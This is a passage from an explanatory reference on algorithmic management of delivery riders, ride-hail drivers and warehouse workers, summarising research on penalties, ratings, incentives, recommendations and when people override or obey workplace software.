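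It is unclear how many crashes all this causes. Sina Online reports 117 crashes involving parcel and food couriers in Shanghai in 2017, which killed nine people and injured 134. These figures show that the work was dangerous, but without a rate per trip or figures from before the deadlines tightened, we can't tell how much of the danger came from the deadlines. In the Shanghai survey, 92% of residents had seen riders break traffic rules. More of them blamed poor safety awareness (59%) than the platforms' rules (46%), though bystanders are not well placed to judge. Riders have been fairly clear that the deadlines add to the danger. Luo Jiankang, a rider quoted by the Ningbo news site cnnb.com.cn in *算法治理落地！美团、淘宝闪购全面取消超时扣款* (2026), said that since the fines ended he no longer panics at a red light.

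### What has replaced the fines?

China's two largest delivery platforms no longer deduct money for late deliveries. Meituan began testing the change for its freelance riders in Quanzhou in December 2024, and Taobao Flash Sale, formerly Ele.me, made a similar change. On 26 November 2026, the All-China Federation of Trade Unions announced that 18 platforms, including these two, had signed agreements on working rules and algorithms that cover more than 25 million workers.

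Riders still face consequences for lateness under the new system that Zhao Wenqi describes in *骑手超时罚款退场！18家平台完成算法协商* (National Business Daily, 2026). Meituan now deducts points for late deliveries, and riders who fall below the required score have to attend training or stop taking orders for a while. At Taobao Flash Sale, late deliveries lower a rider's service score and punctual ones raise it. The company says that lateness no longer affects riders' income, but it pays extra to riders with high scores, so a rider who is often late can still earn less.

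Uber drivers who refused rides used to risk losing access, and now they risk losing rewards instead. Meituan has gone roughly the other way, since its riders used to lose money for late orders and can now lose access. The new penalty may be harsher for a rider who is late every day. But it is probably much safer at junctions, because a rider who runs a red light is trying to save time on a single order, and one late order no longer means an immediate loss of money.

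The first results seem encouraging. In some of the pilot cities, the share of late orders rose by only about 0.8% and complaints fell by 12%, according to the Ningbo report. The fines may have done little to make deliveries faster, or the points may now be doing the same job. The report doesn't name the cities or identify who collected the figures, so we can't tell which is right. It also gives no figures on crashes, which the change was meant to prevent.

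Platforms and regulators have also changed the deadline itself:

- **Red lights.** In July 2026, parts of Suzhou introduced a system that adds the time a rider spends at red lights back to the delivery window, and the three main platforms promised to try it in Beijing. As China's state broadcaster CCTV explains in *从比速度转向比质量 外卖平台如何破解"内卷式"竞争* (2026), the traffic police share the lights' countdown data and the app detects that the rider is waiting at the junction. Riders have to keep the app's navigation open to get the extra time.
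- **Assumed speed.** A national standard of December 2025 tells platforms to assume that an electric bike averages no more than 15 km/h. It is only a recommendation, and the Shanghai regulator notes that no law sets a minimum delivery time.
- **Minimum times.** Shanghai's platforms follow an industry rule that gives riders at least 30 minutes for trips of up to 3 km. At 15 km/h, the ride itself takes 12 minutes, which leaves 18 for the restaurant, the stairs and the handover.
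- **Time windows.** Platforms have begun to show customers a range of arrival times instead of a single minute.
- **Consultation.** Government guidelines published in April 2026 require platforms to hear unions and workers' representatives before they change the rules on assigning orders, setting pay or estimating delivery times.

The red-light system shows that a protective measure can also pressure riders to follow a suggestion. Riders who know a neighbourhood well might prefer to leave the navigation off, but they would then lose the added minutes, so the company doesn't need to order anyone to use it.

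Scores can also promote safety. Meituan rates its riders on safety, based partly on their traffic violations and accidents. The Shanghai regulator says in *对市十六届人大四次会议第0607号代表建议的答复* (2026) that riders with low safety scores receive fewer orders or have to take a safety course, while those with high scores get priority. Meituan also pays bonuses for waiting at red lights. *美团推进算法治理优化* (云飞, 2026), an article on the news site ifeng.com based on the company's own account, puts the total for 2025 at 70 million yuan across nearly 1.28 million awards, or about 55 yuan each.

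Some riders have noticed little difference since the fines for late deliveries ended. Huang Lixiang told reporters that the change hardly affected him directly because he was usually on time, and that he would rather have another five or ten minutes per delivery.

### Do riders mind being guided?

Surveys of Chinese riders suggest that many welcome some of what the software does. In *Online platform algorithmic control and gig workers' turnover intention in China*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) distinguish three functions that other researchers often treat as one: standardised guidance, which tells riders how to do the job; tracking, which records and evaluates how they do it; and behavioural constraints, which limit what they can do. The team gave 242 food-delivery riders two questionnaires, a month apart.

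According to a summary by KeAi, the journal's publisher, riders who reported more constraint and tracking were more likely to want to quit. The study attributes this to relative deprivation, the feeling of being worse off than one ought to be. Riders who reported more guidance were less likely to want to quit, and guidance also weakened the link between the other two functions and wanting to quit. *Research on the Influence Mechanism of Algorithmic Control*, a related survey of 226 riders by Yu, Liu and colleagues, treated algorithmic control as a single thing and found only that more control went with a stronger intention to quit. That single measure cannot show any separate benefit from guidance.

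A larger survey had broadly similar results. In *Looking at both sides of algorithmic control and employee well-being*, Zhang, Ling and Yang (2026) analysed answers collected in three rounds from 435 riders for Meituan and Ele.me in Chongqing. Riders who reported more algorithmic control felt more time pressure and overload, but they also had a clearer idea of what their job required and got more useful feedback. The estimated benefits for job satisfaction were more than twice the harms, while the benefits and harms for emotional exhaustion roughly cancelled out.

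These results suggest that riders don't dislike being told what to do. Few people would object to an app that finds the right entrance to a housing compound. The results also fit fairly well with the evidence from the US and Korea, where riders complained mostly about penalties, hidden rules and orders they couldn't refuse.

But the surveys cannot show that guidance makes riders stay or that constraints drive them out, and Zhang and colleagues say that their data do not support causal conclusions. The riders in Chongqing all worked for one of two companies, so much of the variation in their answers may reflect how they saw the software rather than what it did. A rider who already hates the job may experience an instruction as a constraint when a contented colleague would call it helpful. Spacing the questionnaires a month apart reduces the risk that a passing mood affects all the answers,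 but it does not remove this problem. Station managers also helped the researchers reach the riders, which may have made some riders careful about what they wrote.

These surveys also measured riders' desire to quit rather than actual departures, and, like the interviews with ride-hail drivers, they missed people who had already left. The platforms introduced points and red-light timers gradually, so for a time riders in some cities worked under the new rules while riders elsewhere kept the old ones. Comparing crashes, lateness and departures between those cities would be a better test, and the platforms could do this because they already hold most of the records.

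## What happens in warehouses, where the system sets each task?

Food couriers can usually see an order before deciding whether to take it, even if refusing costs them money. Workers in an Amazon fulfilment centre, a warehouse that assembles online orders, have to fetch whichever item the screen shows next.

*Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) describes this work in detail. Over two years, Cheon followed three online communities run by Amazon workers and interviewed 16 people from 16 centres in 12 US states. She had no direct access to the buildings, and a partnership with Amazon would have limited what she could report. None of the 16 was a manager, and 13 were in their twenties. Many others declined to be interviewed, often because they suspected she worked for Amazon. The study is therefore good evidence of what workers see and do, but weaker evidence of how Amazon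 calculates its figures. The fieldwork ended in 2022, so some of the rules may have changed.

### From one scan to the next

Pickers, who collect items for orders, start by scanning their badge, which ties every later scan to them. They then repeat the same cycle:

1. The screen names an item and its location.
2. The picker scans the container for the order (a "tote"), the location and the item, which confirms that it is the right one.
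3. The system logs the time since the previous scan and displays the next item.
4. It also works out how many items the picker scans per hour, which workers call their "rate", and managers compare this with a target.

Forum members put the target for new pickers at more than 200 items an hour, which allows about 18 seconds for each. They reported a peak-season target of 420, or less than nine seconds an item. One interviewee said the rate calculation included break time too. With a target of 200, a picker who took a 15-minute break during a four-hour stretch would have to average about 213 items an hour for the rest of it. The same interviewee recalled a centre where managers treated even 99.6% of the target as underperformance unless they accepted the worker's excuse.

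The system also records "time off task", which builds up when a worker goes too long between scans. Interviewees put the limit at two to five minutes. Managers may ask what happened and give a warning if they don't like the answer. One worker said more than two hours of time off task meant instant dismissal.

The instruction to fetch an item meets both parts of the definition of a command used for the ride-hail message. Workers can lose their jobs for refusing, and they have little basis for judging the instruction. According to *Fulfilling orders*, a review of Alessandro Delfanti's book on Amazon's warehouses, no individual worker has full knowledge of the inventory, because algorithms manage the process and gather the information it produces. A picker sent to a distant shelf can't easily tell whether the walk is necessary or the route is bad.

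Some of this tracking would be useful even if Amazon had no interest in how fast people worked. The company has to know where its goods are, and one interviewee described mismatches between the warehouse's records and the online store as its "biggest issue". But comparing each picker with an hourly target is a separate decision, since a company can use scans to track stock without doing so.

### What happens when the record is wrong?

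The system tracks scans, which are only part of the work. People who receive, stow, pick or pack goods scan all day, while those who restock workstations or clear away empty totes may scan very little. One worker who trained new staff had to enter a code by hand so that her hours wouldn't look idle.

Even for pickers and packers, the figures can be misleading. Scanners sometimes log people out mid-task, and a stopped conveyor belt lowers the rate of everyone who depends on it. A popcorn machine can count the same as a chocolate bar, although it takes much longer to handle. One worker said clocking out a minute late could appear on his record as a missing hour.

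Workers usually need a manager to correct such errors. If they can explain a gap between scans, the manager can clear it, but one interviewee said his explanations had "varying levels of success". Another learned that the system had recorded an hour of her work as a break. She was on good terms with her managers, so they believed her, but she thought others might have had trouble.

Cheon and Erickson call a manager who checks whether a low figure has an innocent cause a "context prober". They argue that managers were the main source of unpredictability for these workers, whereas ride-hail drivers in earlier research felt they had less control over the software than over people. Managers could also change the records for their own benefit. One worker said some managers hid hours in the system to make their team's output per hour look better.

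A manager who checks the software's figures can save a worker from an unjust warning, but the outcome may then depend on whether the manager likes the worker, so the check doesn't guarantee a fair hearing.

### Tricks

Since the system times scans rather than work, workers can improve their figures by changing when they scan. A stower with ten copies of a book is supposed to scan one, scan the shelf, put the book away and start again. One interviewee instead scanned a single copy and the shelf ten times in a row, then put all ten books away together. A picker printed the barcodes for items and their locations and scanned them at her cart, so she didn't have to walk back and forth in the order the computer set. Others logged out when they got a badly spread-out route, waited five minutes for the system to reassign it, and logged back in to get a new one.

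Workers used similar methods to get more rest. Some left a menu open on the screen while they went to the bathroom, because time with the menu open did not count towards the gap between scans. Workers at neighbouring stations sometimes scanned an item for each other to keep the record active.

Cheon and Erickson divide these responses into three kinds:

- **Active consenting resistance.** Workers accept the target but exploit flaws in the tracking to meet it, as the man with the ten books did.
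- **Passive consenting resistance.** They break a rule without being noticed and keep up their rate. For example, some workstations have no chairs, so people sit on cases of bottled water.
- **Non-consenting resistance.** They avoid the work altogether, for instance by hiding in the restroom or clocking in from elsewhere with a fake GPS location.

The word "consenting" comes from Burawoy's argument that people who play a game at work also accept its rules. Cheon and Erickson observe that most of the tricks help keep productivity rates high, which is also what management wants. That is plausible when a trick saves a pointless walk. But a trick that only makes the figures look better doesn't give Amazon any more output, and a miscounted pile of books could leave an error in the stock records.

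These workers also probably do not consent in the way Burawoy's did. His machine operators were competing for extra pay, and he recalled being told that nobody would push him around, whereas a picker who misses the rate can lose the job. Someone who games a target to avoid dismissal may think the target is unreasonable but have no safe way to say so.

### Why do workers obey the scanner?

A scanner can display an instruction and log the response, but the instruction has little force unless someone is willing to act on the log. Delfanti's *Machinic dispossession and augmented despotism* draws on interviews with Amazon workers and managers to argue that studying the technology alone would be futile. In his account, managers exercise a kind of despotism that digital tools strengthen.

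*Prime suspect* (Vallas, Johnston and Mommadova, 2022) examines how Amazon controls its warehouse workers. Later researchers have adopted its term "techno-economic despotism" for close digital monitoring of people whose employment is insecure. Cheon and Erickson summarise this line of research as showing that monitoring works especially well on people who are not used to stable employment and have few other options. A warning about a low work rate is much more serious for them than for someone with another job offer.

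Work in Amazon's Polish warehouses can be insecure. Miszczynski's *Draining Bodies without Care* draws on 114 interviews at two of them. Amazon directly employed 37% of the workers interviewed at the first site, in 2018, and 64% at the second, in 2023. It also hires through agencies. Full-time staff typically work four ten-hour shifts a week for hourly pay, and their contracts don't say how many items they must handle. They learn how much effort Amazon expects only after agreeing to the hours, whereas Uber drivers offered an hourly guarantee could read its 90% acceptance condition before opting in.

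*Coercion, Consent, and Class Consciousness*, a later study that combined interviews with survey data, found that digital surveillance reinforced managers' coercion and left workers feeling alienated and exploited. But it also found that workers held sharply different views of their conditions, and it links this partly to Amazon's ability to hire people in precarious situations. For such workers, a job with harsh targets may still be the best one available, as driving for Uber was for some of Cameron's interviewees.

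### Can a supervisor overrule the system?

Amazon's warehouse managers still have plenty to do, although some writers expect digital surveillance to make human supervisors less important or even obsolete, as Nataraj et al. (2025) note in *Technology and the labour process*, a study of Indian warehouses. *The Algorithm's Middlemen* draws on interviews with 26 middle managers at Amazon's Polish warehouses, 14 interviewed in 2018–19 and 12 in 2023–25. They included newly hired graduates and people who ran whole shifts or departments.

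These managers had discretion over individual cases. One said they could set aside a bad report if the worker's computer had broken down. Another tried not to quote figures when talking to people about their rates, and began by asking whether they had run into a problem. Managers also used Amazon's "Leadership Principles", its official code of conduct, to argue against a poor evaluation or for a promotion.

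Managers could not use this discretion freely, however. To overrule a figure, a manager needs to know it is wrong. The system may show 20 minutes without a scan but not the reason, and by the time the manager asks, the only evidence may be the worker's own account. The managers had not designed the system either, and much of how it worked was hidden from them.

Checking also takes time. Amazon's Polish workers are organised into teams of about 20. If each worker had two unexplained gaps in a ten-hour shift, and a supervisor needed five minutes to look into each gap, the checks would take 200 minutes, a third of the shift. Accepting the figures takes no time. One manager who tried to treat cases individually said the extra work and explaining made it impossible to keep up.

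Finally, managers can damage their own standing. One said he had sided with workers against the rules too often and lost the support of human resources, which then failed to warn him that someone was setting a trap for him. Another asked two or three questions at an international meeting and got a reprimand the next day for making the warehouse look bad. A third had joined a team of about ten and was the only one left after layoffs and resignations. Amazon also judges managers partly by their teams' performance rates, so a manager who is lenient about a low rate may share the blame.

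A supervisor can therefore keep the right to overrule the system but rarely use it, because each exception requires evidence, time and some personal risk that agreeing with the system does not. Like workers, supervisors have something to lose by refusing, though usually less.

Some managers avoided the problem by overruling the system in secret. Amazon's software forecasts how much work a warehouse will have, and senior managers use these forecasts to plan staffing, though some kept their own spreadsheets. One manager put the error rate at 40% or 50%. His team quietly arranged more leave or overtime instead of arguing, and later found a good story to explain any departure from the plan. Another said that everyone on site knew a rainy summer in Germany would bring more orders, but that the specialists in Seattle had missed the connection.

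We should be careful about the claim that the managers knew better, because the study does not report how often their own forecasts were right, and people tend to remember the times when head office got it wrong. The researchers also found interviewees through personal contacts, which may have attracted unhappy managers. However, they looked for accounts that contradicted the general pattern and compared what they heard with internal documents.

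If the managers were right, however, their secret corrections hid the forecast's errors from head office, because the warehouse had enough staff on the day. *The Algorithm's Middlemen* argues that fixes like this make the system look more reliable than it is. Managers who objected openly could have given the company a reason to improve the software, but they would have taken a greater risk.

The study also criticizes managers' leniency towards workers, arguing that it makes a harsh system look flexible and humane. This may be true of the system as a whole, but it is a poor reason for a manager to let a wrongly recorded absence stand. The worker would receive a warning now, and any reform this encouraged would come much later, if at all.

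### Are other warehouses less strict?

Large warehouses can be run without Amazon's rules. *At the Mercy of the Market* (Kowalski, Pinto and colleagues, 2025) draws on three surveys, one of US warehouse workers in general and two of workers at Amazon and Walmart. Across the industry, jobs were worse in warehouses that ship to online shoppers than in those that supply shops and other businesses. The difference was greatest at Amazon, where workers at sites serving online shoppers reported more intense work, less fairness and more severe injuries than those elsewhere in the company. At Walmart the difference was small or absent, although poor conditions were common there too.

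Kowalski and colleagues attribute this to strategy, because Amazon competes mainly on fast delivery and Walmart on low prices. The companies may differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that speed is the cause, but it suggests that selling online need not make warehouse work much worse. The researchers also warn that rivals may copy Amazon, which would add urgency to the laws that several states have begun to pass to protect warehouse workers.

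Technology also varies within companies. Kowalski (2025), in *Unfulfilled*, surveyed more than 1,500 workers at 16 fulfilment centres of one US retailer. The workers did the same kind of work, but some centres retrieved orders with robots, some with conveyor belts and some with carts that workers pulled by hand. Robots in such warehouses may carry goods between workers or bring whole shelves to them, and in both cases the robots determine the route and the pace.

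Workers in the cart centres reported more authority to make decisions, more use of their skills and more support from supervisors than those in the robot centres. They were also more satisfied and less inclined to quit, even though pulling a heavy cart around a warehouse all day is tiring. Workers with robots gave much the same answers as those with conveyor belts, which suggests that clever software is not the main problem. Both technologies take decisions about movement and pace away from the worker. However, the retailer did not assign the technologies at random, so the cart centres may have been better places to work for other reasons.

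There is stronger evidence that companies can improve these jobs by listening to workers. Kowalski and three colleagues ran a randomised trial in US fulfilment centres without unions. At some sites, a small committee of workers and supervisors collected concerns about safety, work processes and other sources of stress, then ran projects to address them. Over the following year, workers' monthly chance of leaving fell by 1.3 percentage points, from roughly 6.5%, compared with sites without a committee. Workers were also less likely to leave where the committees completed more projects. Another paper on the same committees, based on surveys of workers in 16 centres, found that they reduced psychological distress after six months but had no significant effect after a year.

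## Which features make a suggestion hard to refuse?

A bonus and a hidden fare can both lead a driver to accept the same bad trip, but they do so in different ways. A simple model helps to separate them. It is this reference's own simplification, not an established theory. A person follows a suggestion when:

*estimated value of the suggestion ≥ value of the best alternative − cost of refusal*

The values can include time, effort and risk as well as money. If a person loses nothing by refusing, they follow the suggestion only when it looks at least as good as the alternative. The more they would lose by refusing, the worse a suggestion can look before they turn it down.

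### Why would a driver accept a trip that loses money?

Around 2015, Uber offered some drivers an hourly guarantee. Suppose a driver opts in for three hours at $22 an hour, or $66 in all, on the condition that they accept 90% of requests. Ten requests arrive, and the driver refuses one of the first nine. The tenth is a short trip that pays $3.20 but costs $5 in fuel and wear, a loss of $1.80. If the driver takes it, fares for the three hours come to $48 and Uber adds $18 to reach the guarantee. If the driver refuses it, the acceptance rate falls to 80% and the driver loses the $18.

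| Choice on the tenth request | Fares | Top-up | Cost of the trip | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | $48.00 | $18.00 | $5.00 | $61.00 |
| Refuse | $44.80 | $0 | $0 | $44.80 |

In the model, the final trip loses the driver $1.80, the alternative is worth nothing, and refusing costs $18. The driver accepts because this leaves them $16.20 better off than refusing, and they would accept any final trip that lost less than $18.

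The earlier refusal cost the driver nothing, because total pay was $66 either way, and it saved fuel. If the guarantee had come with no conditions, drivers would have had good reason to refuse most low-fare trips, and Uber could hardly have offered it. But the 90% rule made the whole $18 depend on a single decision.

The other way to get compliance is to make the person rely on the adviser's estimate of the suggestion's value. An app might recommend the airport and forecast a gain of $9, while the driver expects to lose $3. If the driver gives the forecast a weight *w* between 0 and 1, the combined estimate is 9*w* − 3(1 − *w*) = 12*w* − 3. The driver goes once *w* exceeds 0.25, even if staying put costs nothing. A newcomer with no idea what the airport pays might give the forecast almost full weight. Someone who does this out of trust is deferring to the app, but a driver may also rely on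 the forecast because the company has withheld all other information.

These routes need different remedies. Dropping the 90% rule would free the driver on the guarantee to refuse, but it wouldn't help the newcomer, who faces no penalty. Better information would help the newcomer but not the driver on the guarantee, who already knows that the trip loses money. A high rate of compliance doesn't show which route led people to comply, and it may simply mean that the suggestions are good.

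### How does each feature work?

| Feature | How it affects the choice | Route | Evidence from work platforms and similar settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | Leaves little time to form an estimate; letting it run out may count as a refusal | Both | Workers' accounts and company rules |
| Hidden information | Leaves the person with little except the adviser's estimate | Reliance | Policy changes that came bundled with others; one randomised trial of a screen design |
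| Default | Makes refusing an extra step; may also look like a recommendation | Both | Workers' accounts and company rules |
| Monitoring | Lets the company see refusals and act on them | Cost | Comparisons that cannot isolate it |
| Ratings | Tie the customer's opinion to future work | Cost | Before-and-after comparisons |
| Bonuses | Make a refusal more expensive | Cost | An experiment with hypothetical choices |
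| Effort to override | Takes unpaid time, or requires proof | Cost | Workers' and managers' accounts |
| Lack of appeal | Makes a wrong penalty last longer | Cost | Interviews and surveys |

In the model, a $5 bonus for accepting has the same effect as a $5 penalty for refusing.

Features also interact. An Uber driver who lets the timer run out gets a lower acceptance rate, whereas a rider in South Korea's "AI mode" who does nothing is assigned the order. Evidence on timers, defaults and effort comes mainly from people who have used the apps. They can establish how long Instacart shoppers' phones pinged, but not how many orders shoppers took because of the pinging.

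### What do drivers do when they can see more?

In January 2020, Uber began letting drivers in California see a passenger's destination and set their own prices. The travel site The Points Guy reported that drivers could also see the fare in advance and reject trips without penalty. More than a year later, Uber said a third of its drivers in the state were refusing over 80% of requests, according to Fox Business' *Uber considers ending fare-setting policy for California drivers*.

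This suggests that many drivers had previously accepted trips they didn't want. But they gained the information and lost the penalty at the same time, so we can't tell from the figure which mattered more. Pixel Envy's *Uber May Stop Letting Drivers See Destinations and Name Prices in California* quotes a San Francisco Chronicle report that about a fifth of potential passengers were failing to find a ride, a sevenfold increase, but also that the pandemic had reduced the number of drivers. Passengers were refusing rides too. According to Uber, 80% of those matched with a driver who charged more than the normal fare declined the ride and did not try again. Uber was defending its decision to withdraw these features, so it had a reason to emphasize the problems they caused.

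Lyft offers a better comparison. In February 2024, it began guaranteeing drivers in its major markets at least 70% of what their passengers paid each week, after taxes and other outside charges, and showing them how it had divided each fare. Drivers qualified automatically once they finished a trip in a major market. The rest of the country got both changes three months later. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (Li, Liu and Sundararajan, 2026) uses this delay and data on about 47 million rides to compare drivers in and around Los Angeles.

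Drivers' weekly hours rose by between 8.6% and 33.3%, depending on the method. The lower figure is probably safer to rely on. Most of the estimates count a driver as affected from the week of their first trip in the Los Angeles market, when drivers tend to be working more anyway. The 8.6% estimate compares drivers who had worked only in that market with their own behaviour a year earlier.

Drivers may also have become slightly choosier. The time from request to pickup rose by about 2%, cancellations by 0.6%, and the share of trips that began in busy areas by 17%. The longer waits could have other causes, such as traffic in those areas. Still, Lyft got more work out of its drivers while giving them more information and a guarantee with no acceptance threshold. It is less clear which change caused the increase. Drivers who had received more than 70% in every earlier week also worked longer,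 which Li and colleagues take as a sign that transparency had its own effect. But these drivers may also have valued the guarantee as insurance against a bad week.

Font size can affect whether people refuse a suggestion. Uber's standard app showed drivers a passenger's rating before they accepted a ride and the passenger's name afterwards. Drivers were more likely to cancel when the name was more common among African Americans. *Using information to curb racial discrimination* describes a randomised trial in which displaying the rating in a larger font eliminated this bias. Nobody faced a new penalty, so the trial is causal evidence that presentation alone can change what people refuse.

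### Do ratings work through fear?

In *Service Quality on Online Platforms*, Susan Athey, Juan Camilo Castillo and Bharat Chandar used sensor data from drivers' phones to study how Uber's ratings, and the threat of deactivation behind them, affect driving. According to Savchuk's *How Uber Steers Its Drivers Toward Better Performance* (2025), they examined about 6.9 million rides in Chicago in early 2017. After a warning about low ratings, drivers handled their phones less, kept a steadier speed and took more efficient routes.

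Fear of losing the work doesn't seem to explain all of the improvement, which lasted after Uber told drivers they were no longer at risk. *Service Quality in the Gig Economy* (Athey, Castillo and Chandar, 2019), an earlier version of the research, found a strong effect from the first warning, which Uber sent well before a driver's rating was low enough for removal. However, Uber did not send warnings at random. A driver who has just had a bad few weeks will often improve without a warning, so part of the change may be a return to normal.

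Uber did run a randomised test of another form of feedback. Drivers already received a weekly report on their driving, and some also got a dashboard that covered individual trips. Those with the dashboard drove better than the control group, and the worst tenth of drivers improved most. Both groups faced the same rules on deactivation, so the extra information caused the improvement, although drivers may have paid attention to it partly because they feared low ratings. Unlike a recommendation, the dashboard gave drivers facts about their own braking and phone use, which they could act on without trusting Uber to tell them what to do next.

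The effect of monitoring is harder to isolate. In *Do digital platforms reduce moral hazard?*, Liu, Brynjolfsson and Dowlatabadi matched Uber and taxi trips by origin, destination and time. According to Athey and colleagues' summary, Uber drivers were less likely than taxi drivers to take detours on airport trips. But Uber also had ratings, easy complaints and a different fare structure, any of which could discourage detours.

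### When do drivers follow advice about where to go?

Researchers call a message such as "Go to the airport now" a repositioning recommendation. In *On the Relocation Behaviour of Ride-sourcing Drivers*, Ashkrof, Correia and colleagues (2022) asked 576 US drivers to choose between waiting, cruising and following such a recommendation in hypothetical situations. Surge pricing made drivers much more willing to head for an area, and distance made them less willing. Because the researchers varied the situations themselves, they could identify what changed the answers. But drivers used no fuel when they chose a distant surge area in the questionnaire, so they may choose differently on the road.

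*i-Rebalance* (2024) surveyed 99 drivers for Didi, a Chinese ride-hail platform, whom the researchers recruited by ordering rides. The survey asked whether they would accept a recommendation to go to one of nine areas, and told them the income they could expect there. Their answers were influenced by the expected income, how highly they had ranked the area, and how obedient they usually were to the platform's instructions. The last result is close to circular, because people who say they normally follow instructions will tend to say they would follow the next one.

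In *Algorithm Aversion*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied the real decisions drivers made when a large Asian platform introduced repositioning advice. Drivers were less likely to follow the advice when it conflicted with their own experience of that place at that time of day, or when other drivers were doing something else. Refusing on these grounds can be reasonable, although the word "aversion" suggests a prejudice against software. A driver who has often waited in vain outside a particular station has evidence about that station, and other drivers' behaviour is evidence too. The platform had also designed the advice to make the whole system more efficient, so a driver could reasonably doubt that it was best for their own car.

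Experience seems to reduce workers' reliance on recommendations even when they are free to refuse them. In *Learning on the Go*, Jiang and Sinchaisri (2025) analysed 1.2 million orders completed by 5,292 couriers for a retail delivery platform in New York City. The couriers could pick any order from a list in which the platform marked some as recommended. Newcomers relied heavily on the recommendations, while experienced couriers more often chose other orders and generally preferred stores they already knew.

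This fits the model, because a courier who has learned what different orders are worth no longer needs the platform's estimate. But the data are observational, and couriers who stay for months may have been more independent from the start. Couriers also became faster and more punctual with experience, but that doesn't show that ignoring the recommendations helped. They found out within hours how good a recommendation was, while someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject often doesn't find out that quickly.

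### What happened in Peru's environmental agency?

An experiment in Peru tested an optional suggestion and automatic assignment in the same office. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, worked with the agency that enforces the country's environmental law. Its legal analysts prepare sanctions against firms, and a case expires if they take too long. The experiment covered 1,405 cases and 95 analysts in the second half of 2023, and it randomised two things separately:

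- **Who assigned the cases.** Managers chose the cases for 39 analysts. For the other 56, an algorithm drew up the lists, balancing workloads and taking account of which cases were close to expiring.
- **Whether a case came with suggested completion dates.** The dates were not binding. They appeared on 35% of the cases that managers assigned. Among the analysts with automatic lists, 34 saw dates on every case and 22 saw them on half.

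About 40% of all cases were complete by the end of the year. Suggested dates raised timely completion by about 4 percentage points, while automatic assignment lowered it by about 5. Neither detectably affected the size of fines or how often firms appealed. The main estimates are uncertain, as they are statistically significant only at the 10% level and only after adjustment for case and analyst characteristics.

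Automatic assignment probably did worse because the algorithm lacked information the managers had. When managers assigned the work, experienced analysts were 15 percentage points more likely than others to receive a complex case. On the algorithm's lists the gap was only 3 points, and the delays were concentrated in complex cases. The agency ran the algorithm before it had hired 34 of the original analysts. The managers may also have done better than usual, because the experiment left them with fewer people to assign work to.

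The effect of the dates is harder to interpret. When managers had chosen the cases, an analyst was about 5 percentage points more likely to finish a dated case on time than an undated one. On the automatic lists, the difference was close to zero. Ferreira and Cermeño León conclude that suggestions work better alongside managers' discretion, but the estimated difference between the two groups is too imprecise to confirm this.

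Analysts may also have finished dated cases at the expense of undated ones. Those who saw dates on all their automatically assigned cases finished about as many cases as those who saw dates on half. Among the managers' analysts, those with more dated cases finished more overall, but managers had decided who got the dated cases. The suggestion clearly could attract attention, but it is less clear that it increased the total work done.

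In the model's terms, the dates influenced analysts through attention or trust, since missing one carried no formal penalty. Analysts may have suspected, though, that their bosses cared whether they met the dates. Automatic assignment took a decision away from managers, but it did not worsen the consequences of refusal for analysts, because somebody else chose their cases in both groups. The result is therefore evidence about what an organisation loses when nobody with local knowledge can change an assignment, but it provides little evidence about how people perform when they can't refuse one.

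### Is it good when people override the software?

In the warehouses of the Chinese company Alibaba, software tells packers which box to use and what order to pack the items in. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages. Sometimes they had a better solution because they knew something the software did not take into account. Other times the instruction was hard to carry out exactly, or they preferred not to. Overall, the departures made packing slower.

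The researchers trained a program to predict which packages Alibaba's workers would move to a larger box, and adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance instead of trying to enforce the original ones. They then randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm. Among the packages the program flagged, the new algorithm reduced the share that workers moved to a larger box from 29.5% to 23.8%, and cut average packing time by 4.5%.

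The experiment is good causal evidence that a company can reduce refusals by improving its suggestions. Some overrides presumably disappeared because the software now suggested what packers would have done anyway. A company that threatened to dismiss packers might see the same fall in overrides, so a low override rate alone does not show why packers follow the suggestions.

People's overrides can also do harm. At Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, an algorithm sets discounts by default, but managers can replace its prices with lower ones. They did so for about 7% of daily prices. In two experiments, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, blocked some of these changes and measured the effect:

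- The first covered 32,000 products in 12 countries and included only changes that a company formula expected to perform relatively badly. Blocking them raised profits.
- The second covered 650,000 products in eight countries. Blocking every change, good or bad, reduced revenue and had no significant effect on profits. The changes that the formula expected to do well did increase profits.

Zalando's managers follow fashion trends that are difficult to capture in data, but they set the same discount in every country, even where demand differs. A filter that blocks only their weaker decisions could therefore make money. Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando, and profit was a natural measure for a company setting its own prices. Profit would be a poor test of whether a driver should be able to refuse a trip, because the driver's earnings and the company's can move in opposite directions.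 A filter also lets software decide which of the managers' overrides count, so they lose the final say in the cases where their discounts differ most from the formula's.

### Can people choose freely if they can't foresee the consequences?

The driver on the guarantee knew that a second refusal would cost $18, the amount of the forfeited top-up. Often drivers know only that something bad might happen if they refuse. In the model, a 2% chance of losing $900 in earnings also counts as a cost of $18. If the chance is 20%, the cost is $180, and a driver who can't tell which chance is right has to guess. A quick and fair appeal would lower the cost by shortening the period of lost earnings.

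In *Freedom under algorithms*, Donoghue (2025) argues that this unpredictability undermines free choice itself. The argument starts from a feminist conception of freedom, in which people express who they are by making choices that serve their own aims. They can do this only if they can reasonably foresee where their choices will lead. Donoghue imagines a diner who can order any dish on the menu and picks the healthiest, but has no way of eating healthily because the restaurant always brings something that seems random.

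Donoghue gives two reasons why workers under algorithmic management are in a similar position. First, machine-learning systems are hard to predict, even for the people who build them, and companies keep changing them. Second, workers lose the usual social ways of reading a boss. Penalties can therefore seem random to workers, even if the software follows a consistent pattern.

Uber's policy lets drivers cancel a trip over safety concerns without a penalty, but Donoghue cites research in which drivers kept passengers who seemed dangerous because they feared deactivation. In a 2023 survey of 810 Uber and Lyft drivers, two-thirds had lost access to an app at least temporarily. Of those, 18% said they had lost their car afterwards and 12% their home. The Asian Law Caucus and Rideshare Drivers United, which ran the survey, campaign on drivers' behalf, and drivers who had lost access had more reason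 to respond. The figures may therefore overstate how common deactivation is, but its consequences can be serious enough to make even a small risk frightening.

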